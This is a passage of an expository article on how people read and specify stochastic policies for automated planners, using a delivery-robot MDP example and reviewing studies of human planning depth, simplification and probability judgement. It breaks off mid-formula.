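# How people understand stochastic policies and convey what they want from automated planners

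## Policies, and why people cannot read or write large ones in full

A policy, also called a strategy or controller, is a rule that gives an agent's choice in every state it might reach. The agent can be a robot, a trading program or an aircraft's collision warning system. Instead of writing a policy line by line, people usually describe the situation in a mathematical model, state what they want, and run a planner, an algorithm that computes a policy from the model and the stated goals. Operations researchers have worked this way since the 1950s. The output is often a very large table. People still have to convey their intent before the planner runs and judge the resulting policy afterward.

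### The model and its parts

For example, a robot might have to deliver a parcel on an office floor of 20 by 20 cells. Its battery has ten levels, from 0 (flat) to 9 (full). A wall crosses the floor, and its one door is either open or shut. The robot can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west. Staying on a charging dock slowly refills the battery. A run ends when the robot reaches the recipient's cell or its battery goes flat.

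A *state*, written $s$, is a full description of the situation at one moment, as far as the model represents it, such as column 3, row 7, battery at 6, door open. The set of all states, $S$, has 20 × 20 × 10 × 2 = 8,000 members. This description leaves out the robot's history, so the modeller has to assume that the present state holds everything relevant to predicting the next one. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) call this the Markov assumption in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* and point out that it is a property of the model and not of the system itself. If the past matters, for example because the robot must visit the mailroom first, the modeller can add a variable that records whether it has done so, which doubles the number of states to 16,000.

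An *action*, $a$, is one of the robot's five options. Its effects may depend on chance, and the *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$. Suppose each move lowers the battery by one level with probability 0.2, and the door switches between open and shut with probability 0.1 at every step. Moving east from the state above then has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 probability of taking the robot to column 4 with the battery and door unchanged. The other outcomes are a lower battery (0.18), a shut door (0.08), or both (0.02). States, actions and transition probabilities like these make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP.

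A deterministic policy $\pi$ gives one action for each state. A *stochastic policy* gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action in each state. For example, an agent in front of the shut door might stay with probability 0.7 and move south with probability 0.3. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) defines policies this way, so a deterministic policy is a special case with all the probability on one action. Designers sometimes want the randomness, for instance to keep an opponent from predicting the agent.

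Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, a single run of states and actions. Two runs of the same policy can differ, because the battery and the door vary by chance. To rank policies a planner needs numbers, and the *reward function* $R$ supplies them: say −1 for every step, +100 for delivery and −200 for a flat battery. The *value* of a policy is its expected total reward,

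$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid \pi, s_0)\, R(\tau),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. (For runs with no natural end, planners usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that the sum stays finite.) When only reaching the goal matters, the value is simply the probability of reaching it.

Suppose the robot starts in one corner with a full battery, the recipient is in the opposite corner, 38 moves away, and the door is propped open. A policy that never charges reaches the recipient in about 66% of runs and has a value of about −39. A policy that always refills at a dock halfway, where restoring one level takes ten steps on average, reaches the recipient in about 99% of runs and has a value of about 21. Neither is likely to be the best available, since a policy that checked the battery at the dock and skipped charging when it had enough left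 to finish the trip would probably do better. A policy is *near-optimal within ε* if its value is at most ε below the best achievable.

Planners can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of a run, using the relation

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s') \Big].$$

The right action in one cell therefore depends on how good the later states are, which in turn depends on things far across the floor. As a result, a reader cannot tell from a single entry of the policy why that action was chosen.

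### How large a policy gets

With five actions in each of 8,000 states, the robot has $5^{8000}$ possible deterministic policies, or about $10^{5592}$. Writing one down takes 8,000 entries. A person who spent five seconds on each entry would need eleven hours to read the list, and would then know what the robot does in each state but not necessarily how often its battery runs out. A stochastic policy takes 32,000 numbers, four per state, since the fifth probability follows from the other four. This is also a small example, and with ten doors instead of one there would be about 4.1 million states.

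The wish behind all this fits in a sentence: deliver the parcel and never run out of charge.

Real policies are much larger. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, chooses among five horizontal advisories, such as "weak left" or "clear of conflict". In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) describe its decision logic as five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million states, so reading all five at five seconds a state would take about 71 years nonstop. They also compressed the tables without loss into diagrams that merge repeated parts, mainly to save memory and allow formal checks. The diagram for one table still had 483,638 nodes after software reordered the variables to reduce it from 902,180. Kinská and colleagues remark that even domain experts cannot understand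 such a table, which has millions of rows and no visible structure.

### Reading a policy and supplying intent

In aircraft collision avoidance, people both specify what they want and inspect the resulting policy. Designers of the ACAS X family of systems express their intent as penalties, with a large one for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone has to tune these penalties carefully to balance safety against needless alarms. The planner then computes the policy as a table. People inspect it through slices, which are plots that fix all but two variables and colour each point by the chosen action.

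Katz and colleagues present slices of the policy from a simplified version with three actions. In one region, a collision is imminent but the policy gives no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would avoid the collision and an alert would gain nothing. In another, both aircraft are in level flight at nearly the same altitude, and the policy delays the alert until it is clearer whether the intruder will pass above or below. Both entries are right given the penalties, but a reader who saw either one without explanation could easily mistake it for a fault and "correct" it. Engineers also validate the system through simulated encounters and flight tests.

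Engineers wrote the decision logic of the older system, TCAS, as many if-then rules, and changing any of them can shift collision risk and alarm rates in ways that are difficult to predict. *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) argues more generally that specifying behaviour for every state is usually infeasible, since even an experienced driver has never considered many of the states an autonomous car might meet. Knowing how a system works also does not let people foresee what it will do. The paper cites earlier research which found that users' mental models of systems are incomplete and unstable, and that people have trouble "running" those models to get a prediction.

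Supplying intent matters because a planner optimises the statement it receives, even if the person meant something else. In the corner-to-corner trip, suppose the designer sets the penalty for a flat battery at 5 instead of 200. The policy that never charges now has a value of about 28, against 23 for the one that always stops at the dock. A planner choosing correctly between the two would pick the policy that strands the parcel in a third of its runs. The one-sentence wish is not enough either. If the dock is 19 moves away, each of the first nine moves might drain a battery level, so no policy for that trip can guarantee that the battery never goes flat. Somebody has to say how much risk is acceptable and how much delay to accept in order to reduce it.

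Reading a policy matters partly because it helps people catch such mistakes. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016) notes that a designer who understands a computed policy may go back and fix the model or the specification, and that the authorities who approve a system may also want a readable description. Amir and colleagues list reasons for users as well, including choosing between agents, working alongside one, and deciding how much autonomy to grant it. A person who can state a goal precisely but cannot judge the policy has no good way to notice that the statement left something out. Without the ability to state goals precisely, though, a person may see that the robot behaves badly and not know which number to change.

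### Why a compact model does not give a readable policy

The delivery robot's full transition table would hold 5 × 8,000 × 8,000 = 320 million probabilities, but the robot can be described in a paragraph by using variables (position, battery, door) to represent states and specifying how each variable changes. Researchers call such a model *factored*. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot with six variables and 400 states. The full table for moving counterclockwise has 160,000 entries, while the factored version needs only 66 parameters because most variables do not affect one another.

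A policy can sometimes shrink along with the model. For example, "always go north" is a complete policy however many states there are, and Boutilier and colleagues draw a policy for their robot as a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state. But Liberatore (2011) proved in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* that for some compactly described MDPs, every optimal policy takes more than polynomial space, even in compressed form, unless the polynomial hierarchy (a ladder of complexity classes) collapses, which theorists consider unlikely.

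Allender, Arora and colleagues independently showed, in *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, that the same problem applies to near-optimal policies. In their proof, a verifier with limited computing power and a coin to flip questions a prover with unlimited power, who tries to convince it that a claim is true. They turn this into an MDP in which the state is the verifier's memory, the actions are the bits of the prover's replies, and reward comes only when the verifier accepts. The model is compact because each bit of memory changes according to a few other bits, but a good policy has to produce replies that convince the verifier. If a small circuit could represent that policy, small circuits could also solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe they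 cannot. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar gap in MDPs built from logic puzzles, where very simple circuits can represent the model but representing the optimal policy is NP-complete.

These are constructed worst cases, and an office robot's planning problem is probably nothing like them. They rule out a general method for turning every compact model into a compact good policy. Length here means the size of the circuit that computes the policy, and a policy with a small circuit could still be far too hard for a person to follow.

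### Tests of understanding

The sounder measures of whether people understand a policy are comprehension tests, which are tasks with a right answer. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists several.

The most common test is to have people predict an action. The person sees a state, usually with some explanation or a readable version of the policy, and picks what the agent will do next. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, participants get states from Atari games together with the policy and work out the action by hand. The test is easy to score, but according to Gyevnar and Towers, people can sometimes guess the answer, and one action explains little about a run of hundreds or thousands of actions. With a stochastic policy, even someone who knows it perfectly can mispredict the action. If the robot waits at the door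 with probability 0.7, they will be right only 70% of the time, so researchers have to ask for the probabilities to make the test fair. Studies with people are also expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) replaces them with a proxy, the time and memory a computer needs to work out the action.

Another way to test understanding is to ask people whether a policy meets a requirement. For the delivery robot, the requirement might be that the battery never reaches zero, which nobody can check by looking at one state at a time. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people a set of formal constraints on an agent's movements and asked whether every plan obeying them would win a game of capture the flag. With three answers to choose from, people were right 45% of the time. They were reading a specification rather than a policy,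 but a safety reviewer has to answer the same kind of question about either.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man under different reward functions, one of which rewarded losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people the explanations and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53.0% of the time with video clips of the agent in similar situations, 34.9% with a forecast of upcoming rewards, 28.7% with a sentence naming the next action, and 22.5% with an image highlighting the influential parts of the screen.

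Many studies skip such tests and ask people to rate their own understanding. Towers and colleagues also collected these ratings, which were a poor guide to how well people understood. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of the next-action sentences 3.50 and of the video clips 3.56, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the clips. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on a next-action sentence, they were right 20.8% of the time.

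## How far people plan ahead and how they simplify

To predict a policy over a whole run, or to write one, a person has to follow branching sequences of actions in their head. Psychologists have studied how well people do this when they plan for themselves. The number of sequences grows quickly with each step. Two options at each step give 256 sequences of eight steps, and the delivery robot's five options give 390,625. People don't check them all, so most of the experiments are about what they skip.

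### Which branches people skip

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave 46 volunteers a task with six states, shown as boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes. Each move won or lost a fixed amount, and people had to earn as much as they could in two to eight moves. A few moves carried a large loss, sometimes followed by a win of 140. The loss was 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. People who faced the loss of 140 could always avoid it and still earn the maximum. In the other two groups, avoiding the large loss sometimes meant missing the best sequence.

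All three groups tended to stop evaluating a sequence once it reached the large loss, and they did so no less often when it cost them money. Among models fitted to people's choices, one that evaluates every sequence to the end predicted 77% of choices, while the best model predicted 91%. The best model lets evaluation stop early, with a separate probability for stopping right after a large loss, and adds a learned attraction to boxes that had paid well before. For 40 of the 46 people, the fitted probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. People also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal wins, but this did not account for the early stopping.

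Huys and colleagues call the habit of not looking past a large loss reflexive, though it depended on how much people had to work out. People would accept an early loss of 70 to reach the win behind it, but they missed the same loss and win when these came deeper in a longer sequence. Other work makes human planning look more flexible. *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (2022) used mouse tracking to follow what people considered, and found that they adapt their planning strategies. Both results could easily be right, since someone can adapt their planning in general and still be bad at looking past a large loss.

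### How many steps ahead

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measures how far ahead people plan in a variant of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. The researchers fitted a search program to each player's moves. The program scores positions by counting patterns of pieces, extends the most promising line of play, drops low-scoring branches and overlooks some patterns at random. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play in the fitted search. In games between people, the program predicted the player's exact move 40.8% of the time.

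Thirty people played five sessions each, and their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. They found the same two changes in 1,000 users of a mobile version. In a separate experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time, they planned deeper but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

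The model fits people best at a depth of 4 to 6 moves, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. This number probably overstates how much people hold in mind. Noise in the model builds up along each line of play, so only the first few moves amount to a concrete plan. The model's search also often continues after its choice has settled, and the estimated depth falls when the search stops sooner. Depth still increases with practice when the search stops sooner, so the increase is better supported than the absolute number.

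Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, treat the board-game study as a contribution to an old debate about whether experts search further or just recognise more patterns. The two explanations overlap. Better players in the study were also better at rebuilding positions from memory, and recognising patterns more quickly would leave them time to examine more positions.

People who are new to a game seem to search less than experts. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* models them with a simpler way of scoring positions and a shallower search than an expert model, which looks about five moves ahead. This matters for reading policies because someone reviewing a new policy is usually a beginner at the task.

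Depth also depends on what counts as a step. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path on a phone screen to collect up to eight gems without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some problems but led to a dead end in others, which required planning several gems ahead. People tended to start with a plan about as deep as the problem required, from one gem to eight. Collecting eight gems can take many more than eight moves, so people may be able to plan quite far ahead when a problem divides easily into parts.

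### Leaving details out

People also make planning easier by simplifying the problem before they search. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between the usefulness of the resulting plan and the effort of keeping details in mind.

Suppose someone is driving the delivery robot by remote control, with a full battery and a map of the floor. The straight aisle to the recipient takes 12 moves, but crates block it after the seventh. Another aisle takes 16 moves. A trolley stands in a far corner, away from both aisles. Each detail is an effect that the driver can include or ignore, such as "moving into the crates leaves the robot where it is". The calculation goes as follows:

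1. Choose a set of details, $c$, and ignore the rest.
2. Find the best plan, $\pi_c$, for the simplified floor.
3. Carry out that plan on the real floor and record its result, $U(\pi_c)$. With a cost of 1 per move, this is minus the number of moves.
4. Subtract 1 for each detail in the set.

The value of the simplified representation is then

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|,$$

where $|c|$ is the number of details. A driver who ignores the crates goes seven moves down the straight aisle, comes back seven, and then takes the other aisle, for a total of 30 moves.

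| Obstacles kept in mind | Moves on the real floor | Cost of details | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Trolley only | 30 | 1 | −31 |
| Crates only | 16 | 1 | −17 |
| Both | 16 | 2 | −18 |

The driver does best to remember the crates and forget the trolley. (In the original model, the plan never changes after an obstacle gets in the way, so ignoring the crates would be even worse.) Even an obstacle on the route may not be worth remembering. Going around a single box in an open area takes two extra moves whether the driver planned for it or noticed it on arrival, so remembering it only adds mental effort.

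Ho and colleagues first tested the idea by having 161 people each solve 12 mazes with seven obstacles and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the model included. In a harder test, 78 people solved mazes with obstacles that affected the best route but lay far from it. They then had to say which of two obstacles had been present, and the model predicted which ones they remembered.

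People might remember an obstacle just because they looked at it or moved past it. To check, the researchers had 88 other people view the same patterns for the same time without planning, and 80 more follow a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped predict the planners' memory after accounting for both groups. It also remained predictive when tested against ten other predictors, including distance from the route and several kinds of search.

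The model doesn't explain how people find a good simplification. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible sets, and planning with each of them takes far more work than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues say that their calculation is not meant to describe the mental process. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a process that needs less computation. A person starts to imagine a route, looks along it, and adds an object only when it seems likely to matter. The robot's driver would imagine the straight aisle, notice the crates, switch to the other aisle and never consider the trolley. In another of the maze experiments, people had to hover over hidden obstacles to reveal them, and this model fits the data from that experiment better than the original does. *How attention simplifies mental representations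 for planning* reused the mazes and found that spatial attention also shapes which obstacles people represent. The newer work mostly revises the account of how people simplify, and the basic finding that they plan with a reduced version of the problem still holds.

People can also keep using a simplification after it stops being useful. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) adds a penalty for switching representations. If the penalty equals five moves, a new shortcut that saves the driver three is not worth noticing. Two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, tested this. According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, people steered around blocks with notches that were of little use at first but could serve as shortcuts in some mazes. A model with both penalties explained when people planned well, when they planned badly and how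 long they took.

### Choosing places to aim for

Another way to simplify a long trip is to split it. Suppose a search checks every cell one move away, then every cell two moves away, and so on. On a large open floor, finding a target 20 moves away can mean checking 841 cells. If the planner first aims for a halfway point, each half means checking at most 221 cells, or 442 in total.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, propose that people choose subgoals partly to make planning easier. Their measure penalizes both route length and search time, so a slightly longer route through a familiar café can be the better choice if it is much easier to work out. Whether a subgoal helps depends on the search method. For example, a searcher who wanders at random does worse if required to pass through the halfway point.

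Earlier studies often used maps with an obvious bottleneck, where most theories predict the same subgoal. Correa and colleagues instead drew 30 maps at random from the 11,117 possible connected networks of eight locations. Participants practised moving between locations, seeing only the connections from their current location apart from occasional looks at the full map. Then, for each of ten trips, they named a location they would visit along the way. The analysis covered 806 participants whose practice routes were reasonably efficient.

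Among the theories that derive subgoals from a principle of good planning, the one based on how much search planning takes fit best. A simple rule of thumb, choosing the location that lies on the most shortest paths, fit even better. On the robot's floor, this rule would favour the door, since every trip across the wall goes through it. The link between people's stated subgoals and the routes they took was real but modest. When several routes were equally short, people took one that passed through their stated subgoal 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a random choice among those routes.

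### When people carry out a computed policy

Sometimes a person carries out a machine's plan. For example, a warehouse worker might follow a computed policy for packing boxes. The worker has to recognise the current state before looking up the action, and states can look alike.

Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2022), in *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty*, model two consequences. A person may mistake one state for another and take the wrong action. They may also stop to check again, which costs time. Their model assumes that checking is more likely when the states a person has in mind call for different actions. If the policy gives the same action in all of them, the person can act without knowing exactly which one is right. The probability of checking in state $s$ is

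$$p_{\text{check}}(s) = \psi_0 + (1-\psi_0)\,\psi_1\, q(s),$$

where $\psi_0$ is the chance of checking even without a conflict, $\psi_1$ scales the effect of a conflict, and $q(s)$ is the probability that the person is torn between states with different actions.

In their simulations, $\psi_0$ is 0.05 and $\psi_1$ is 0.9. Suppose two corridors look alike, so that a person is unsure which one they are in 40% of the time and would guess wrong 20% of the time. If the policy assigns "north" to one corridor and "east" to the other, the person checks again with probability 0.39, takes the right action with probability 0.49 and takes the wrong one with probability 0.12. If it assigns "north" to both, they take the right action with probability 0.95 and otherwise check. The person thus carries out a deterministic policy stochastically, and how random their actions are depends on how the policy treats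 similar states. A policy that would be best if followed exactly can therefore do worse than one that gives up a little value to avoid such conflicts.

The planner can take this into account, but finding the best policy of this kind is computationally hard. On 5-by-5 grids, a method that improves the policy one state at a time found the best policy or came very close. On 10-by-10 grids, its policies reached 91% to 97% of an upper limit on the achievable value.

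Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also tested this with people, using a small grid in which each position had its own colour, including two similar greens and two similar reds. Sixteen people saw colours for half a second each and matched them to a list, with the option of looking again. The researchers used their mistakes and repeat looks, which were mostly on the greens and reds, to set the values in an average model of a person. Another 20 people then moved through the grid by following two policies, one that was optimal if followed without mistakes and one that allowed for confusion between colours. The researchers excluded one participant who seemed to be guessing. The average cost of a run was 1.45 lower with the policy that allowed for confusion (one-sided p = 0.0147), on a grid where reaching the goal earned 10.

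This is decent evidence that the effect exists, but the study was small. The test compared individual runs, three per person under each policy, so it had fewer independent observations than runs. The task also tested brief colour recognition, and a worker with more time might make fewer mistakes. Gopalakrishnan (2022), in *Incorporating Human Cognitive Limitations Into Sequential Decision Making*, takes the idea further by trading value directly against policy complexity.

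### From people's own plans to instructions for a machine

These findings make it plausible that people would convey intent better through goals and abstractions than through full policies. A person who looks a few moves ahead and ignores most details would struggle to fill in a policy with 8,000 entries, whereas stating a goal leaves the search to the planner.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give another reason, which is that goals combine in ways that behaviours do not. They imagine a rat that knows the best route for collecting a large cheese and a small blue one, and the best route for collecting the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals and replanning gives a route that collects all three. They also point out that some simplifications don't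 change the plan. For example, someone planning a drive can leave bike paths off the map because cars can't use them.

However, none of the planning experiments had people instruct a machine. Correa's participants named subgoals for trips they would make themselves, and the people in Ho's mazes simplified while planning how to move the dot themselves. A simplification that works for a person's own plan can fail as an instruction, because a detail that makes no difference to their plan may make a difference to the planner's. For example, someone who asks for delivery in the fewest moves may not mention the meeting room, since they would never drive a robot through a meeting. The planner will send the robot through the room if the shortest route goes that way.

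Stating goals doesn't remove the need to think ahead. The designer who set the penalty for a flat battery at 5 instead of 200 had stated a goal, but would still have needed to foresee that skipping the dock would then score higher. If people stop looking ahead when they reach a large loss, they may also forbid too much, such as a low battery on a trip where running it down briefly is the best option. Someone used to one way of seeing the task may keep stating the goal in those terms after the floor has changed. These are guesses from the planning experiments, and testing them would require people to instruct a planner and then judge what it does.

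The same simplifications make it harder to learn what people want by watching them. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not mind the risk, or may not have thought about the ice. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses Ho's model to estimate which details a person tends to ignore.

The experiments on pruning, the board game, the mazes and subgoals also leave a gap for stochastic policies, because the same move always had the same immediate effect. The board game had an unpredictable opponent, but nobody had to plan around a door that might shut by chance. Van Opheusden and colleagues caution that people may plan differently when chance plays a part.

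## Randomised choice and the human reading of chance

A stochastic policy adds a second source of chance to the one already in the world. When the delivery robot waits at the shut door, the door opens with a probability that the planner cannot change. If the robot also chooses its next action at random, the planner sets the probability of each action. Lebichot, Guex and colleagues (2018), in *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration*, model travel through a network where the agent controls the probability of each next step at some points and the environment fixes it at others.

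A person watching the robot's position sees only the combined effect. Under policy $\pi$, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$P^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Suppose a robot on a wet floor ends 30% of its steps in the cell where it began. It may try to move at every step but slip 30% of the time, or it may never slip but follow a policy of staying put with probability 0.3. Drying the floor would keep the robot from getting stuck only in the first case. A deterministic policy can also look random. If the robot heads for the dock whenever its battery level falls to 3, a bystander who can't see the level will see the robot leave its route on some trips and not on others.

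### When a planner needs randomness

A planner that has a single number to maximise and sees the full state usually gains nothing by randomising. The value of a mixture lies between the values of the policies in it, so the planner may as well use the best one. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, note that some policy with no memory and no randomness is optimal for discounted total reward and for long-run average reward. According to *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the same is true for reaching or avoiding a set of states.

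A limit on a second quantity changes this. Suppose a fast route earns 10 on average and has an accident probability of 0.10, while a slow route earns 4 and has no accidents. The designer allows an accident probability of at most 0.05. A robot that takes the fast route with probability $p$ earns $4 + 6p$ and has an accident with probability $0.10p$, so the limit allows any $p$ up to 0.5.

| Policy | Value | Accident probability | Within the limit? |
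|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0.10 | No |
| Always slow | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast half the time | 7 | 0.05 | Yes |

The best permitted deterministic choice earns 4 and the best mixture earns 7. But the 0.05 is an average over the robot's coin toss. Once the coin lands, the trip has an accident probability of either 0.10 or 0. A designer who meant that no trip should carry a risk above 0.05 would reject the mixture, and would have to state the limit differently to keep the planner from choosing it.

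Main and Randour give a similar example with a commuter who can cycle or wait for a train during a strike. No deterministic policy gets the commuter to work on time with probability above 90% while keeping the average journey under 27 time units. Choosing at random between "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" meets both requirements. They prove that for a broad class of objectives, randomness is useful only for balancing one objective against another.

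Their result assumes that the agent can see the state and remember as much as it needs. Without memory, an agent may have to randomise even for a single goal. Suppose the recipient's cell lies between two dead ends that look identical to the robot's sensors, and the robot is equally likely to start in either. A robot that always goes east reaches the recipient from the western end but pushes against a wall forever from the eastern one. If it instead chooses east or west by coin toss at each step, it gets there from either end, in two steps on average. A robot that can remember its last move needs no randomness. It can go east, then west if that failed, which takes 1.5 steps on average.

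*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) describes this exchange of randomness for memory more generally. In one example with two targets, a deterministic policy without memory can reach each target with probability 0.7, or reach one for certain and never the other. A deterministic policy that acts differently on its first visit to one state reaches the first target for certain and the second with probability 0.8. Other problems can require an arbitrarily large amount of memory.

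The most familiar reason to randomise is the presence of an opponent. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) presents a small game in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower learns the policy before responding. The leader earns at most 3 by committing to a single action, but 3.5 by tossing a fair coin between the two actions, because the follower still makes the response that suits the leader and the leader collects the larger payoff half the time. In 2007, Los Angeles International Airport began scheduling security staff with a system based on such games. Lebichot and colleagues list other uses of randomness, including exploring an environment that may have changed and spreading traffic over several roads.

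Sometimes variation in the environment can replace random choice by the policy. If a robot's starting points are spread evenly along a line, it can take the fast route whenever it starts in the left half. That policy is deterministic, yet half of its trips are fast. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on a general result of this kind, which says that deterministic policies can achieve every combination of discounted values that stochastic ones can if neither the start nor any move puts positive probability on a single state.

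### What watching runs can teach

People can learn about a policy by watching it, but chance makes this slow. If a task has twenty steps and each succeeds with probability 0.9, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. An observer who sees mostly successful steps may be surprised by how often the runs fail.

Rare failures are harder to learn about because they may not turn up at all. If a policy fails with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-q)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, an observer needs

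$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 clean runs. A single failure raises the number to 473. The delivery policy that always recharges strands the parcel in about 1% of runs, and someone who watches it 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure.

Learning the policy's own probabilities takes even longer. To estimate the robot's 0.7 chance of waiting at the door to within 0.1, again with 95% confidence, an observer needs to see about 81 visits to that state. If the state comes up once in a hundred runs, the observer must watch roughly 8,100 runs, and the policy has thousands of other states.

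People in experiments see far fewer runs. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched ten runs and then predicted whether the agent would succeed from a new starting state. They were right 63% to 69% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the runs. Each group had about 20 people.

### How people judge probabilities

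People also make systematic errors when they are given the probabilities instead of having to estimate them by watching. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people overestimate the chance that every step in a long chain succeeds, apparently because they start from the probability of one step and adjust it too little. In the twenty-step task, they would start near 0.9 and settle on an estimate well above the correct 0.12.

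People also expect random sequences to alternate more often than they actually do. Under the half-and-half policy, the robot has a 46% chance of taking the same route at least five times in a row at some point in twenty trips. An observer could easily conclude that the robot had settled on a route or broken down.

Single probabilities cause trouble too. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (2020) summarises earlier findings that people give too much weight to low probabilities and too little to high ones. A common formula for this is

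$$w(p) = \exp\!\big[-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\big],$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the distortion. With $\alpha = 0.65$, people would treat the 5% accident risk as about 13% and a 90% chance of success as about 79%. This would make the twenty-step task look worse than it is, whereas the error with chains makes it look better. No single correction to the displayed numbers would therefore fix both.

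One remedy is to use natural frequencies, which are counts within a concrete group. Psychologists have found that these help people revise a probability when given new evidence. For the two routes, the statement would be "Of 100 trips, 50 take the fast route, and 5 of those 50 end in an accident." This separates the robot's choice of route from the chance of an accident, whereas "5% accident risk" combines them. Natural frequencies might also help people understand a larger policy, but that is a guess.

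The format matters, though. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) cites a study of medical decisions in which people did better with "67%" than with "2 out of 3". This isn't really evidence against using natural frequencies, since "2 out of 3" only rewrites one percentage and leaves out the nested counts that make natural frequencies useful. The paper also cites a study in which people gave numbers less weight when they had anecdotal evidence too. If that holds for policies, people could give a video of one crash more weight than an accurate accident rate shown beside it.

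### Direct tests with randomised policies

Few studies directly test how well people understand randomised policies. The closest use games in which the policy covers a single repeated situation.

Shachat and Swarthout (2003), in *Do We Detect and Exploit Mixed Strategy Play by Opponents?*, had 102 students each play a game with two moves, Left and Right, 200 times. The students did not know that their opponent was a computer that played Left with a fixed probability, which ranged from 19% to 91% across students. If that probability was 67%, a student's two moves would earn the same on average. At any other probability, one move would earn more. The screen showed the full history of play.

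Most students moved towards the better reply when the computer's probability was more than about 15 percentage points from 67%. Closer to 67% they often did not, but they also had little to gain. In the last 100 rounds, 33 of the 102 students did not clearly favour the better reply, and some failed to exploit a computer that played Left only about 30% of the time. So people can detect a strong bias in a coin-like policy if they can see a long record of its choices. But with a policy as large as the delivery robot's, an observer may see many states only once or never.

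Pita and colleagues tested how people choose when they see the probabilities themselves. In their main experiments, 178 students tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors while three pirates guarded doors at random. Before choosing, a student saw no earlier rounds, 5 earlier rounds, 20 earlier rounds, or the exact probability that each door would have a guard. The students earned money for successful thefts and lost some when caught.

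The researchers compared several planners for the pirates. One assumed that thieves read the probabilities correctly and respond perfectly. Another allowed for imperfect choices and assumed that people pull the probabilities towards equality, so that they perceive the probability of option $x$ as

$$\hat{P}(x) = \frac{\alpha}{|X|} + (1-\alpha)\,P(x),$$

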